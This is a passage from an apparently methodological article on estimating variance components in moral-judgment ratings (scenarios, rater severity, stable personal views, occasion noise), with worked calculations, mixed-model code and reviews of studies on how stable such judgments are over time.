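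Labels that give the minority's answer may be more common in the harder version of the ETHICS test than in the rest of the dataset. The team built that version from the examples that two small models got most wrong, and a model that has learned the majority's answer is likely to get a scenario wrong when the label gives the minority's. Nobody can check this without the original judgments.

Filtering out contested examples remains common. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset modeled on ETHICS, also excludes examples with split evaluations. A clean subset is useful, for instance, for checking that a model recognizes plain cruelty. A project can keep such a subset without discarding the other scenarios if it publishes every scenario with all its labels, marks those that pass the filter, and measures agreement on the marked ones among raters who did not help select them.

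## Estimating the variance components

When every rater has judged every scenario, the variance components can be calculated by hand. In the invented example below, three raters score four scenarios from 1 (entirely acceptable) to 7 (entirely wrong), then again two weeks later. Each cell shows the average of a rater's two scores for a scenario, followed by the two scores.

| Scenario | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
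|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a partner's private messages | 7 (7, 7) | 6 (7, 5) | 5 (6, 4) | 6 |
| Reporting a relative to the police | 6 (5, 7) | 3 (3, 3) | 3 (3, 3) | 4 |
| Telling a friend a comforting lie | 4 (4, 4) | 4 (3, 5) | 1 (1, 1) | 3 |
| Leaving a party without a goodbye | 3 (4, 2) | 3 (2, 4) | 3 (3, 3) | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

### The calculation by hand

The calculation starts from the twelve cell averages and ignores the separate scores for now. It measures how far the scenario averages lie from the overall average of 4, squares those distances, and multiplies by 3 because each scenario average covers three raters:

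3 × [(6 − 4)² + (4 − 4)² + (3 − 4)² + (3 − 4)²] = 18

The same step for the raters, whose averages each cover four scenarios, gives

4 × [(5 − 4)² + (4 − 4)² + (3 − 4)²] = 8

The squared distances of all twelve cells from 4 add up to 32, which leaves 32 − 18 − 8 = 6 for the residual. The residual is whatever the scenario and the rater's severity don't explain. For example, Rater 1 is one point stricter than average, and the average rating for reporting a relative is 4, so Rater 1's expected rating is 5. The actual rating is 6, so the residual for that cell is 1.

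These sums depend on the number of scenarios and raters, so the next step is to divide each one by its degrees of freedom, which gives its mean square. The degrees of freedom are 3 for the four scenarios, 2 for the three raters, and 3 × 2 = 6 for the residual.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What the mean square estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 18 | 3 | 6 | Residual + 3 × scenario component |
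| Rater | 8 | 2 | 4 | Residual + 4 × rater component |
| Residual | 6 | 6 | 1 | Residual |

The last column is needed because the scenario averages would differ a little even if people in general judged all four acts equally wrong. Each average covers only three raters, and their individual departures don't cancel out exactly. Subtracting the residual removes that part:

- scenario component: (6 − 1)/3 = 1.67
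- rater component: (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75
- residual: 1.00

If we had only the averages, we couldn't tell whether the residual of 1.00 consisted of stable personal views, occasion noise, or both.

The residual can be split into occasion noise and stable personal view by using the two separate scores each rater gave each scenario. The variance of two scores is half their squared difference, so a 7 and a 5 have a variance of 2²/2 = 2. The scores differ by 2 points in six of the twelve cells and are equal in the other six. The average variance is therefore (6 × 2 + 6 × 0)/12 = 1.0, which is the occasion noise in a single judgment. Averaging two judgments halves this noise, so it contributes 0.5 to the residual, and the other 0.5 is the stable personal view.

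| Source | Variance of a single judgment | Share | Standard deviation in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.67 | 42.6% | 1.29 |
| Rater severity | 0.75 | 19.1% | 0.87 |
| Stable personal view | 0.50 | 12.8% | 0.71 |
| Occasion noise | 1.00 | 25.5% | 1.00 |

Rater 1 scored reporting a relative 5 at first and 7 two weeks later, for an average one point above the expected 5. Rater 3 scored the comforting lie 1 both times, one point below the expected 2. Only Rater 3's difference from the expected score appeared in both ratings, although the averages alone would suggest that the two raters held equally strong personal views.

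The standard deviations are worth reporting alongside the variance shares. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who grow attached to them, cautions that a component can account for a small share of the variance and still have a sizeable standard deviation. In the table above, severity accounts for less than a fifth of the variance, yet a rater one standard deviation stricter than average scores everything almost a point higher.

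This method counts any change between the two sessions as noise, even if everyone became stricter in the second. A fuller analysis estimates separate variance components for sessions. Leder, Goller and colleagues did this in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), in which 95 women rated 100 paintings and 100 faces twice, a week apart. None of the session components exceeded 4.1% of the variance, so treating them as noise would have changed the results little.

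### Mixed models for incomplete data

The hand calculation requires a complete table, and few real datasets have one. Researchers usually fit a mixed model instead, which uses the same equation for a judgment but can estimate the components from whatever cells are filled. The analyst estimates a separate value for each fixed effect, such as the overall mean, and a variance for each set of random effects, such as the raters.

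Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4*, describe a widely used package for the statistical language R. With one row of data per judgment, the model for the example is

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | scenario) + (1 | rater) + (1 | scenario:rater),
     data = judgments)
```

The first `1` stands for the overall mean. The terms in parentheses add variance components for scenarios, rater severity and stable personal views. The residual is occasion noise. If each rater judged each scenario only once, the analyst has to leave out the `scenario:rater` term.

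Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is the usual way to fit the model. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, but it underestimates them because it treats the overall mean as known rather than estimated. In the example, the three rater averages are 5, 4 and 3, and their squared distances from the mean of 4 sum to 2. Dividing by 3, the number of raters, gives a variance of 0.67, while dividing by 2 gives 1.00. Dividing by one less than the number of raters makes the estimate right on average, and REML makes a similar correction for the whole model. In a complete table with no negative estimates, REML gives the same components as the hand calculation.

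Some programs use ordinary maximum likelihood by default. *Mixed-model Log-likelihood Evaluation Via a Blocked Cholesky Factorization* (2025) describes one of these, MixedModels.jl for Julia, which matches lme4's results once the user switches it to REML. The difference between maximum likelihood and REML estimates is small with 60 raters but large with three.

The model can grow with the design. The two-stage project in the previous section had two versions of the question and raters in three countries. Its first stage could use

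```
lmer(score ~ version * country + (1 | scenario) + (1 | scenario:version)
     + (1 | scenario:country) + (1 | rater) + (1 | scenario:rater),
     data = judgments)
```

Version and country are fixed effects here because two versions and three countries are too few to estimate a variance. Their interactions with scenarios can still be random because there are 30 scenarios. Each rater needs a code that is unique across countries, or the software will treat the first Indian rater and the first Japanese rater as one person.

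Two recent projects show how researchers use these models when cells are missing. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fitted crossed random effects to crowdworkers' ratings of dialogues, with only about five raters per dialogue. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026) sets out a plan in which a second person labels only some of the social media posts. The plan is to use REML, report intervals, and analyze the labels from before the coders resolve their disagreements. Using unreconciled labels matters for moral data too, because reconciled labels no longer contain the disagreement that the analysis is meant to explain.

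Missing ratings are still a problem when raters choose which scenarios to judge. If people skip the scenarios they feel most strongly about, the estimate of the personal-view component will probably be too small.

Bayesian fitting is the main alternative to REML. The analyst starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible for each standard deviation, and updates it with the data. The result is a range of plausible values for each component, none of them negative. The analyst can also calculate the probability that, for example, personal views account for more variation than severity. When a facet has only a few levels, the prior can largely determine the answer, so an analyst with data from three or four countries should try several priors and report how much the result changes.

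### Yes/no and ordered answers

Many moral datasets record only "wrong" or "not wrong". An analyst can code these answers as 1 and 0 and use the methods above to estimate variance components for the raw labels. But the variance of a binary label depends on the share of people who answer "wrong". It is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for an act that half of people call wrong and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for one that 95% call wrong. Scenarios near either extreme therefore seem to have little disagreement of any kind.

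A logistic mixed model handles this by assuming that an unobserved leaning lies behind each answer. The leaning is the sum of an overall mean, a scenario term, a rater term and a random part, and the person answers "wrong" if the total is above zero. This unobserved scale is the latent scale. In symbols, if p is the probability that a given rater calls a given scenario wrong,

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + ν_s + ν_r

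Nobody can observe how spread out the random part is, so the model fixes it. It assumes a logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. The share of variance due to scenarios is then

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_r + 3.29)

The residual variance of 3.29 sets the model's scale and is not estimated from the raters' answers. If raters answered more erratically, the residual would stay at 3.29 and the estimated variances for scenarios and raters would shrink. With repeated judgments, the analyst can add a component for stable personal views, and the 3.29 then represents only noise.

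Shares on the latent scale are usually larger than shares of the raw labels. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, explain that the raw-scale counterpart of the 3.29 residual variance is approximately 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never less than 4 and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. In their simulated data on male beetles of two colors, differences between populations accounted for 22.6% of the variance in color on the latent scale but 19.5% with the raw-scale residual.

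This happens because a yes/no answer discards information. Someone who thinks an act is barely wrong and someone who is appalled by it both answer "wrong". Equal steps on the latent scale also change the probability of that answer by unequal amounts. A move from 0 to 2 raises it from 50% to 88%, while a move from 2 to 4 raises it only from 88% to 98%.

The choice of scale depends on what the analyst wants to know. Latent shares suit questions about people's underlying leanings, but they can't be used directly to calculate how many yes/no labels to collect. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* gives the same warning for medical trials, where some software reports the latent figure by default. Citing earlier work by Goldstein and colleagues, *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion* also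 limits the latent scale to yes/no answers that could reflect an underlying continuous quantity. Wrongness fits that description well, but whether a text mentions a religious rule probably does not.

A similar model with several cutoffs can handle ordered answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. A person gives a 1 if their leaning is below the first of six cutoffs, a 2 if it is between the first and second, and so on. The model estimates the cutoffs, so it doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used such a model for language models' ordered answers to moral dilemmas, and found that the fit improved when the model allowed answers to vary between repetitions as well as between dilemmas.

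### Example: the Contextual MoralChoice survey

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports variance estimates for human moral judgments, which are rarely published. Its dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, consists of dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law", and the other keeps it. Most dilemmas also come in altered versions. One states the good consequences of breaking the rule, another vividly describes the suffering that breaking it would relieve, and a third replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

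Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, most of them European and under 35. Each person saw one version of each dilemma and chose once between its two actions. They fitted a logistic model with crossed random effects for people and dilemmas and a fixed effect for each version.

They report 0.55 for participants and 1.25 for scenarios. Their notation identifies these as standard deviations, so the calculation has to square them.

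| Source | Variance on the latent scale | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.55² = 0.30 | 6% |
| Scenarios | 1.25² = 1.56 | 30% |
| Personal views and noise together | 3.29 | 64% |

Anyone who mistook the two figures for variances would get 11% for participants and 25% for scenarios.

The model predicts that a typical person facing a typical dilemma in its original version would break the rule 61% of the time. The figure is 73% for a person one standard deviation more willing to break rules and 47% for a person one standard deviation less willing. Differences between dilemmas have a larger effect. A typical person would break the rule 84% of the time in a dilemma one standard deviation above average in rule-breaking, and 31% of the time in one equally far below.

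The remaining 64% can't be divided further, because nobody answered the same version twice. The instructions told participants to go with their gut feeling, which could have increased the noise, but the data can't confirm this. Converting the estimates to the scale of the raw yes/no answers raises the undivided part to roughly 74%, with about 22% for scenarios and 4% for participants.

The context effects show that a clear effect can account for little of the variance. All three altered versions made people more willing to break the rule, by 8 percentage points for consequences, 11 for suffering and 12 for closeness, and each effect was highly significant in the model. But if the four versions were equally common, the differences between them would contribute only about 0.07 to the latent variance, or about 1% of the total.

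This model also assumes that a version has the same effect in every dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer examined the differences between dilemmas separately, by correlating the shifts among humans with those in language models. But if participants were spread evenly over the versions, only about 33 people saw each version of each dilemma. Chance alone would then give the measured shifts a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across dilemmas. The observed standard deviations were 11 to 16 points, so the survey provides little information about which dilemmas are most sensitive to context, and the correlations are hard to interpret.

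### Negative and zero estimates

The estimate of a variance component can be negative, even though a variance can't be. If occasion noise in the worked example had been 2.4 instead of 1.0, the estimate of the personal-view component would have been 1.00 − 2.4/2 = −0.20. Negative estimates usually occur when the true component is small and the estimates are imprecise.

The standard practice is to report a negative variance estimate as zero. In larger designs, where some components are calculated from others, the analyst also has to decide when to set it to zero. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) kept negative estimates while solving for the remaining components and changed them to zero only for reporting. This keeps the change to one component from distorting those calculated from it. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*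 (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, set negative estimates to zero before calculating reliability.

Mixed-model software generally doesn't allow negative variance estimates, so the lowest estimate it can give is zero. lme4 gives a "singular fit" warning when this happens. In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) studied how often it happens by simulating plant heights on two to eight mountains, with 5,000 datasets for each number of mountains. The true variance between mountains was always above zero, but with few mountains, many of the estimates were exactly zero. Ordinary maximum likelihood produced more zeros than REML.

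Discarding the datasets with zero estimates made the results worse, because the remaining estimates were too high on average. The same bias can arise across a field if researchers publish a country component when the estimate is large and drop it from the model when the estimate is zero. A zero estimate should stay in the results, with an interval that shows how large the component could still be.

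### Too few levels

The number of raters, scenarios or countries limits how precisely anyone can estimate the variance between them, no matter how many judgments each contributes. The table below gives the 95% interval for a variance in the best case, where the study measures every level without error and the levels are normally distributed.

| Number of levels | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit, as a multiple of the estimate |
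|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 0.72 | 1.5 |

With only three countries, the true variance between countries could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to almost 40 times as large. With the 20 scenarios in Contextual MoralChoice, the scenarios' estimated 30% share of the variance could be from about 20% to 48%, even before allowing for other sources of error. It still appears safely larger than the participants' 6% share.

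Rules of thumb for the minimum number of levels in a random effect differ by field: Oberpriller and colleagues cite five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. They advise researchers who want an average effect to start with a random effect, however few levels there are, and switch to fixed effects if the fit is singular. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* reports that with fewer than five levels, mixed models estimated average effects about as well as ordinary regression, but their estimates of the variance between levels could be biased. A G study is meant to estimate those variances, so switching to fixed effects would not serve its purpose.

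Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a study of text labels. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another for 500 items. Two months later, they judged whether they accepted each other's labels and explanations. In a logistic model of acceptance, the variance was 1.16 between the people judging and 0.94 between items. Chew and colleagues concluded that the disagreement came more from stable differences between annotators than from difficult items.

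The estimate of 1.16 comes from four people. Even in the best case, its interval runs from about 0.4 to 16, so we can't tell from the data whether people or items mattered more. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that variance components can be hard to separate with few annotators, and recommend more raters, crossed designs and repeated judgments.

### Ceilings and careless raters

A scale with a top score can make raters appear to have personal views they don't have. Suppose one rater is always two points stricter than another, and the lenient rater gives four acts 2, 4, 6 and 7. The strict rater would give 4, 6, 8 and 9, but the scale stops at 7, so the recorded scores are 4, 6, 7 and 7. The gaps between the raters are then 2, 2, 1 and 0. A linear model treats these uneven gaps as a difference of opinion about particular acts. Because the cap has the same effect in the second session, the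 difference also looks stable.

Analysts can check for a ceiling effect by plotting the scores. If many scores are at the top of the scale and raters differ less on the worst acts, a model for ordered answers is a better choice, since it treats the top score of 7 as "this wrong or worse". Including scenarios with less extreme acts also helps.

A ceiling effect can also make reliability look poor even when raters agree. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a reliability of only 0.60 for ratings of one safety-related quality of language models. Reliability was low because almost all the models scored near the maximum, which left little variance between them, and not because the raters disagreed unusually often. A set of scenarios that all describe plainly wrong acts would have the same problem.

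Careless raters who click at random add noise, while those who give every scenario the same score look like people with unusually stable views. If a fourth rater joined the worked example and answered 4 to everything in both sessions, their views would appear perfectly stable.

| Component | Three raters | With the careless fourth rater |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Rater severity | 0.75 | 0.38 |
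| Stable personal view | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Occasion noise | 1.00 | 0.75 |

One careless rater in four halves the scenario component and makes personal views look larger than noise, when the reverse was true before.

Analysts can use repeat judgments to identify raters who click at random, because their two sets of answers barely correlate. This doesn't identify raters who always give the same score, but checking the spread of each rater's answers does. Removing raters for disagreeing with the majority is riskier, since it also removes people with sincere minority views. Analysts can run the model with and without the suspicious raters and report both results.

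### Intervals and rankings

If a table reports variance components without intervals, readers may rank them even when the estimates are too imprecise to support a ranking. In the worked example, the same three people judged the same four acts in both sessions, but the estimated scenario component is 3.14 when the first session is analyzed separately and 0.25 when the second is.

Ordinary standard errors are a poor guide to this uncertainty. An interval based on them extends equally far above and below the estimate, but a variance can't be negative and may be many times larger than its estimate. Leder and colleagues quote a warning that standard errors are "woefully inadequate" for this purpose, so they reported no intervals. Readers therefore can't judge which differences between the components are real.

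A parametric bootstrap gives an interval for each variance component without assuming that the interval is symmetric. The analyst uses the fitted model to simulate perhaps 1,000 datasets with the same design and estimates the components in each one. The middle 95% of a component's estimates form its interval. To compare two components, the analyst counts how often one is larger than the other. If the component for personal views is larger than the one for noise in only 600 of the 1,000 datasets, the data don't support a ranking.

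An interval around a variance estimate covers only the uncertainty that the model allows for. It doesn't show whether ratings hit a ceiling or a rater was careless, and it can't separate sources of variance that the design combined. When answers aren't on a continuous scale, the estimates can also depend on the software. Nakagawa and colleagues found that R packages agreed less closely on models of such answers than on ordinary linear models, and they recommend checking results in more than one package.

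## How much comes from scenarios, raters and momentary noise

Very few studies of moral judgment estimate the components for scenarios, severity, personal views and noise together. Some studies measure how much scenarios differ, and others measure how often people contradict themselves. Combining their results gives a rough size for each component.

### Differences between scenarios

When people rate everyday behavior, differences between scenarios account for roughly a third to a half of the variance in individual ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analyzed two datasets in which raters scored the social acceptability of actions on a five-point scale. Scenarios accounted for 34% of the variance in Social-Chem-101, where most raters were American crowdworkers, and 51% in NLPositionality, where the raters were volunteers from 87 countries.

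In Contextual MoralChoice, the 20-dilemma survey from the previous section, scenarios accounted for a smaller share, about 22% of the variance in raw yes/no answers. Dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, so they cover a narrower moral range than a set that runs from holding a door open to stealing from a friend. Adding ten plainly cruel acts to the survey would probably have raised the scenario share without changing anybody's opinions. A low scenario share is therefore weak evidence that raters are unusually divided, and a share from one dataset doesn't apply to another with a different mix of scenarios.

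### Severity and stable personal views

Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, estimated variance components for the "moral circle", the set of people, animals and other entities that a person considers worthy of moral concern. Their two studies had 836 participants from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The entities (targets) correspond to scenarios, and the participants (judges) correspond to raters. Targets, judges and their interaction each explained substantial variance, and the interaction explained as much as either targets or judges alone.

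The judge component corresponds to severity, in that some people extend more concern to everything than others do. The interaction reflects differences over particular targets. For example, someone with an average level of concern overall might care much more than most people about fish and much less about robots.

Unless people rated the same targets more than once, the interaction between judges and targets also contains occasion noise, which can make up most of it. In an invented example, targets, judges and the interaction each account for a third of the variance, and noise makes up a third of the disagreement about any one target. Because that disagreement combines the judge and interaction shares, noise is 22% of the total variance. Stable personal views then account for 11% instead of 33%, a third as much as differences in judges' overall severity.

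A severe rater, who gives every act a high score, may have stricter morals or may use the top of the scale more freely. One check is to ask the same raters a practical question, such as whether an employer should discipline someone for the act. If those who give high scores also recommend discipline more often, their severity is not just a result of how they use the scale.

In Contextual MoralChoice, where people chose between actions instead of giving ratings, general differences between participants accounted for only 4% of the raw variance. This may be partly because choices leave less room for differences in how people use a scale.

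### Ratings of the same dilemma a week apart

A person's rating of a moral dilemma only moderately predicts the rating they will give a week later. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had people rate the same six dilemmas in three sessions, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing one death. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". Nearly all were British. The analysis included 288 people for the first two sessions and 241 for the third.

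The table compares the first two sessions. A rating "switched sides" if it crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Dilemma | Correlation between sessions | Ratings that changed | Ratings that switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting poison gas toward one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Killing a patient to transplant the organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Luring a shark toward one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
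| Killing a hostage so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Smothering a baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half the ratings changed, but most changed only in degree. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.6 points on average, more than half the length of the scale.

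The correlation for one dilemma shows how much of the disagreement about it is noise. Everyone is judging the same dilemma, so differences between scenarios play no part. Only severity and stable personal views carry over from one session to the next:

correlation = (σ²_r + σ²_sr) / (σ²_r + σ²_sr + σ²_e)

A correlation of 0.66 means that about two-thirds of the variance between people persisted for a week and about one-third was noise. The correlation between the second and third sessions was 0.74, so about a quarter of the variance was noise.

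The published sizes of the changes can also be used to estimate the noise roughly in scale points. Counting unchanged ratings as zero, the average squared change between the first two sessions was about 2.6. Half of that, 1.3, is the noise variance, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If noise is 34% of the disagreement, the total variance is about 3.9. Two people rating the same dilemma would then typically differ by about 2.8 points, compared with 1.6 points between one person's ratings a week apart.

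Between the second and third sessions, the noise variance fell to about 1.0, while the total variance stayed at about 3.8. People may have become more consistent with practice or remembered their earlier answers, or the less careful participants may have dropped out.

The organ transplant dilemma shows why it helps to report rates of change along with correlations. It had the fewest changed ratings but the second-lowest correlation. Most people probably rated it near "definitely should not", and this ceiling effect lowered the correlation by leaving little variation between people.

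An earlier study of dilemmas by Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66, but it measures something different. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five yes/no answers, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who present the match as a replication, correlated single ratings on a seven-point scale. Averaging removes some of the noise, and the yes/no format adds some.

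Each of these correlations covers only one dilemma, so it combines raters' general severity with their stable views of that dilemma. Because the same people judged all six dilemmas three times, a full G study of the data could separate the two.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

People are more likely to contradict themselves when a choice is close. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. In the larger of two studies, the analysis covered 52 people, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

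Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's choices that matched that person's usual choice. Stability averaged 86% to 88% for the three contested pairs, so 12% to 14% of choices departed from the usual one. This departure rate is lower than the rate at which two answers from the same person differ. Someone who chooses patient A in 17 of 20 presentations departs from their usual choice 15% of the time, but two of their answers picked at random differ about 27% of the time.

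The last two columns below are estimates from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Pair of patients | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability | Two people's answers differ | One person's two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 47% | 20% |
| Contested 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 50% | 19% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 40% | 17% |
| Clear 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
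| Clear 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Clear 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The share of disagreement that is noise is the last column divided by the one before it. For the contested pairs, it is a little over 40%. The rest must be stable personal views, because raters can't differ in severity when they have to choose one of two patients.

For the clear pairs, people disagreed with themselves about as often as with one another, so nearly all the unusual answers were momentary departures rather than lasting minority views. A lone dissenting label is probably noise if the case is obvious, but more often reflects what the rater thinks if the case is contested. The evidence comes from only six pairs of patients and 52 people, so other kinds of scenarios need their own repeated trials.

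Boerstler and colleagues also compared statistical models of people's choices. Models trained separately on two sessions from the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The first figure understates people's self-consistency, so the gap of six percentage points understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. Each same-person model was trained on only one session, while the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, and models trained on less data are less accurate and therefore agree less. Even for an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules perfectly, the models of separate sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time.

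Personal views and noise together make up 74% of the raw variance in Contextual MoralChoice, and the dilemma and kidney studies allow a rough estimate of each one's share. If noise makes up 26% to 42% of all disagreement between raters, as in those studies, it accounts for about 20% to 33% of the total variance, and stable personal views account for about 41% to 54%. This estimate extrapolates across different questions and participants, but it suggests that personal views are the largest component when people judge hard dilemmas.

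Noise can account for a much larger share of disagreement in other labeling tasks. In the test of offensive-language labels described earlier, raters contradicted themselves about 80% as often as they contradicted each other, so by this estimate noise accounts for about 80% of the disagreement.

### Slips, indecision and changes of mind

A person may give a different answer the second time because of a slip, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong option. They may also be undecided, finding the considerations so evenly balanced that they could give either answer on a given day, or they may have changed their mind. More careful data collection would reduce slips but not resolve indecision. After a real change of mind, the newer label better records the person's view.

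Slips explain little of the instability in the kidney study. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On clear pairs, where a slip would be easy to spot, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time, compared with 12% to 14% on contested pairs. A small misreading could still reverse a close decision without affecting an obvious one, so carelessness may account for some of the difference.

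Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either. Answers were no more stable when Boerstler and colleagues left out the fastest ones. On each contested pair, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (on one pair, 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1).

One would expect people to deliberate longer when they are undecided. To test for indecision, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. Among the contested pairs, participants changed their choices more often when their own scores for the two patients were close. The test is partly circular, because the repeated choices were among those used to estimate the weights. Someone who alternates between two patients will tend to get similar estimated scores for them, whatever the reason for alternating.

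In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from choices that were not repeated. They analyzed choices from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual choices about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were again less stable when the estimated scores were close, and people who used more features in their decisions were also less stable.

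Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for real changes of mind in the dilemma ratings. A change based on reasons should usually last, but people who switched sides on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of switching again between the second and third. Scales of open-minded and reflective thinking did not consistently predict who changed. The 16% of participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas made 17% of the rating changes, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else.

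Repeated switching is evidence against a lasting change of mind, but it doesn't show whether the rater was undecided or answered by mistake. One mistaken answer in the second session produces two switches, one away from the rater's usual view and one back to it.

The switches were also spread widely among participants. If every rating had the same 14% chance of switching sides, 40% of people would switch on none of the six dilemmas, 40% on one and 20% on two or more. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and about 21%. Instability therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from a small group of erratic raters, so excluding a few people would not remove most of it.

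Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested two other explanations. The first was that people become more confident and give more extreme ratings the second time, but ratings that changed without reaching or crossing the midpoint became more extreme only 45% of the time. The second was that sacrificial dilemmas are unusually hard, but the correlations for these dilemmas were similar to those in earlier studies of moral questionnaires. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) also found that judgments of dilemmas and of general moral statements were about equally stable. Neither comparison included short everyday scenarios like those in ETHICS, so we still don't know how stable judgments of those scenarios are.

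Some views may also change gradually. Keswani and colleagues modeled each participant's choices in each session and found that each participant's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people also relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is correct.

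Three or more sessions help to separate lasting change from noise. Suppose r₁₂ is the correlation between people's ratings in the first and second sessions, and likewise for the other pairs. If the amount of noise is the same in every session and changes in one interval don't predict changes in the next, then

share of variance that is not noise = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Noise lowers all three correlations equally, but lasting changes accumulate and lower r₁₃ the most. Suppose, as an invented example, that r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.70. If r₁₃ is also 0.70, the estimated reliability (r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃) is 0.70, so 30% of the variance is noise and there is no lasting change. If r₁₃ is 0.49, the estimate is 1.00 and all the instability is lasting change. If r₁₃ is 0.60, the estimate is 0.82, which indicates both noise and lasting change.

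To distinguish indecision from slips, a project can ask raters how sure they are, offer "I can't decide" as an answer, and ask for a short reason. It can also repeat some scenarios within a session, since raters who contradict themselves within an hour have probably not changed their values.

Asking raters to confirm an answer measures momentary noise less well than asking the question again later. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), a dataset of moral ratings for actions described with images and text, the software asked annotators to reconfirm a rating when a model's rating differed by at least one point. They changed it in 6.9% of 5,284 cases. This figure probably underestimates the noise in independent judgments, because the annotators were reviewing an answer they had already given.

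Scores without explanations are also hard to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same chatbot response 63 once and 85 another time. The paper suggests that this person was engaged but had no settled view, though a careless annotator could have given the same two scores.

### How much demographics explain

Raters' demographics, such as age, gender and education, explain little of their disagreement. When Hu and Collier used demographics to predict individual ratings, allowing for differences between the texts, these explained 9.7% of the total variance in Social-Chem-101 and 0.5% in NLPositionality. The figure was at most 10.6% in the other eight datasets, which covered tasks such as rating toxicity and politeness, even though some included raters' attitudes and behavior. By contrast, demographics, attitudes and behavior together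 explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

The percentages for ratings are shares of a total that includes differences between scenarios, which no fact about a rater could explain. Facts about raters explain about 15% of the disagreement between raters in Social-Chem-101 and about 1% in NLPositionality. The reason for the gap is unclear. The NLPositionality volunteers often left out personal details, which would weaken any relationship between those details and their ratings. In Social-Chem-101, a few prolific crowdworkers may have supplied many of the labels, in which case a combination of age, gender and education could identify one strict person instead of a strict group.

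Hu and Collier's model assumes that each characteristic shifts ratings by the same amount on every text, so it can detect that one group is harsher overall but not that two groups object to different things. In the second invented dataset from the first section, A and B disagree with C and D about which act is worst. If A and B were older raters and C and D younger ones, age would account for the whole disagreement, but the model would attribute 0% of it to age because the two groups have the same average rating.

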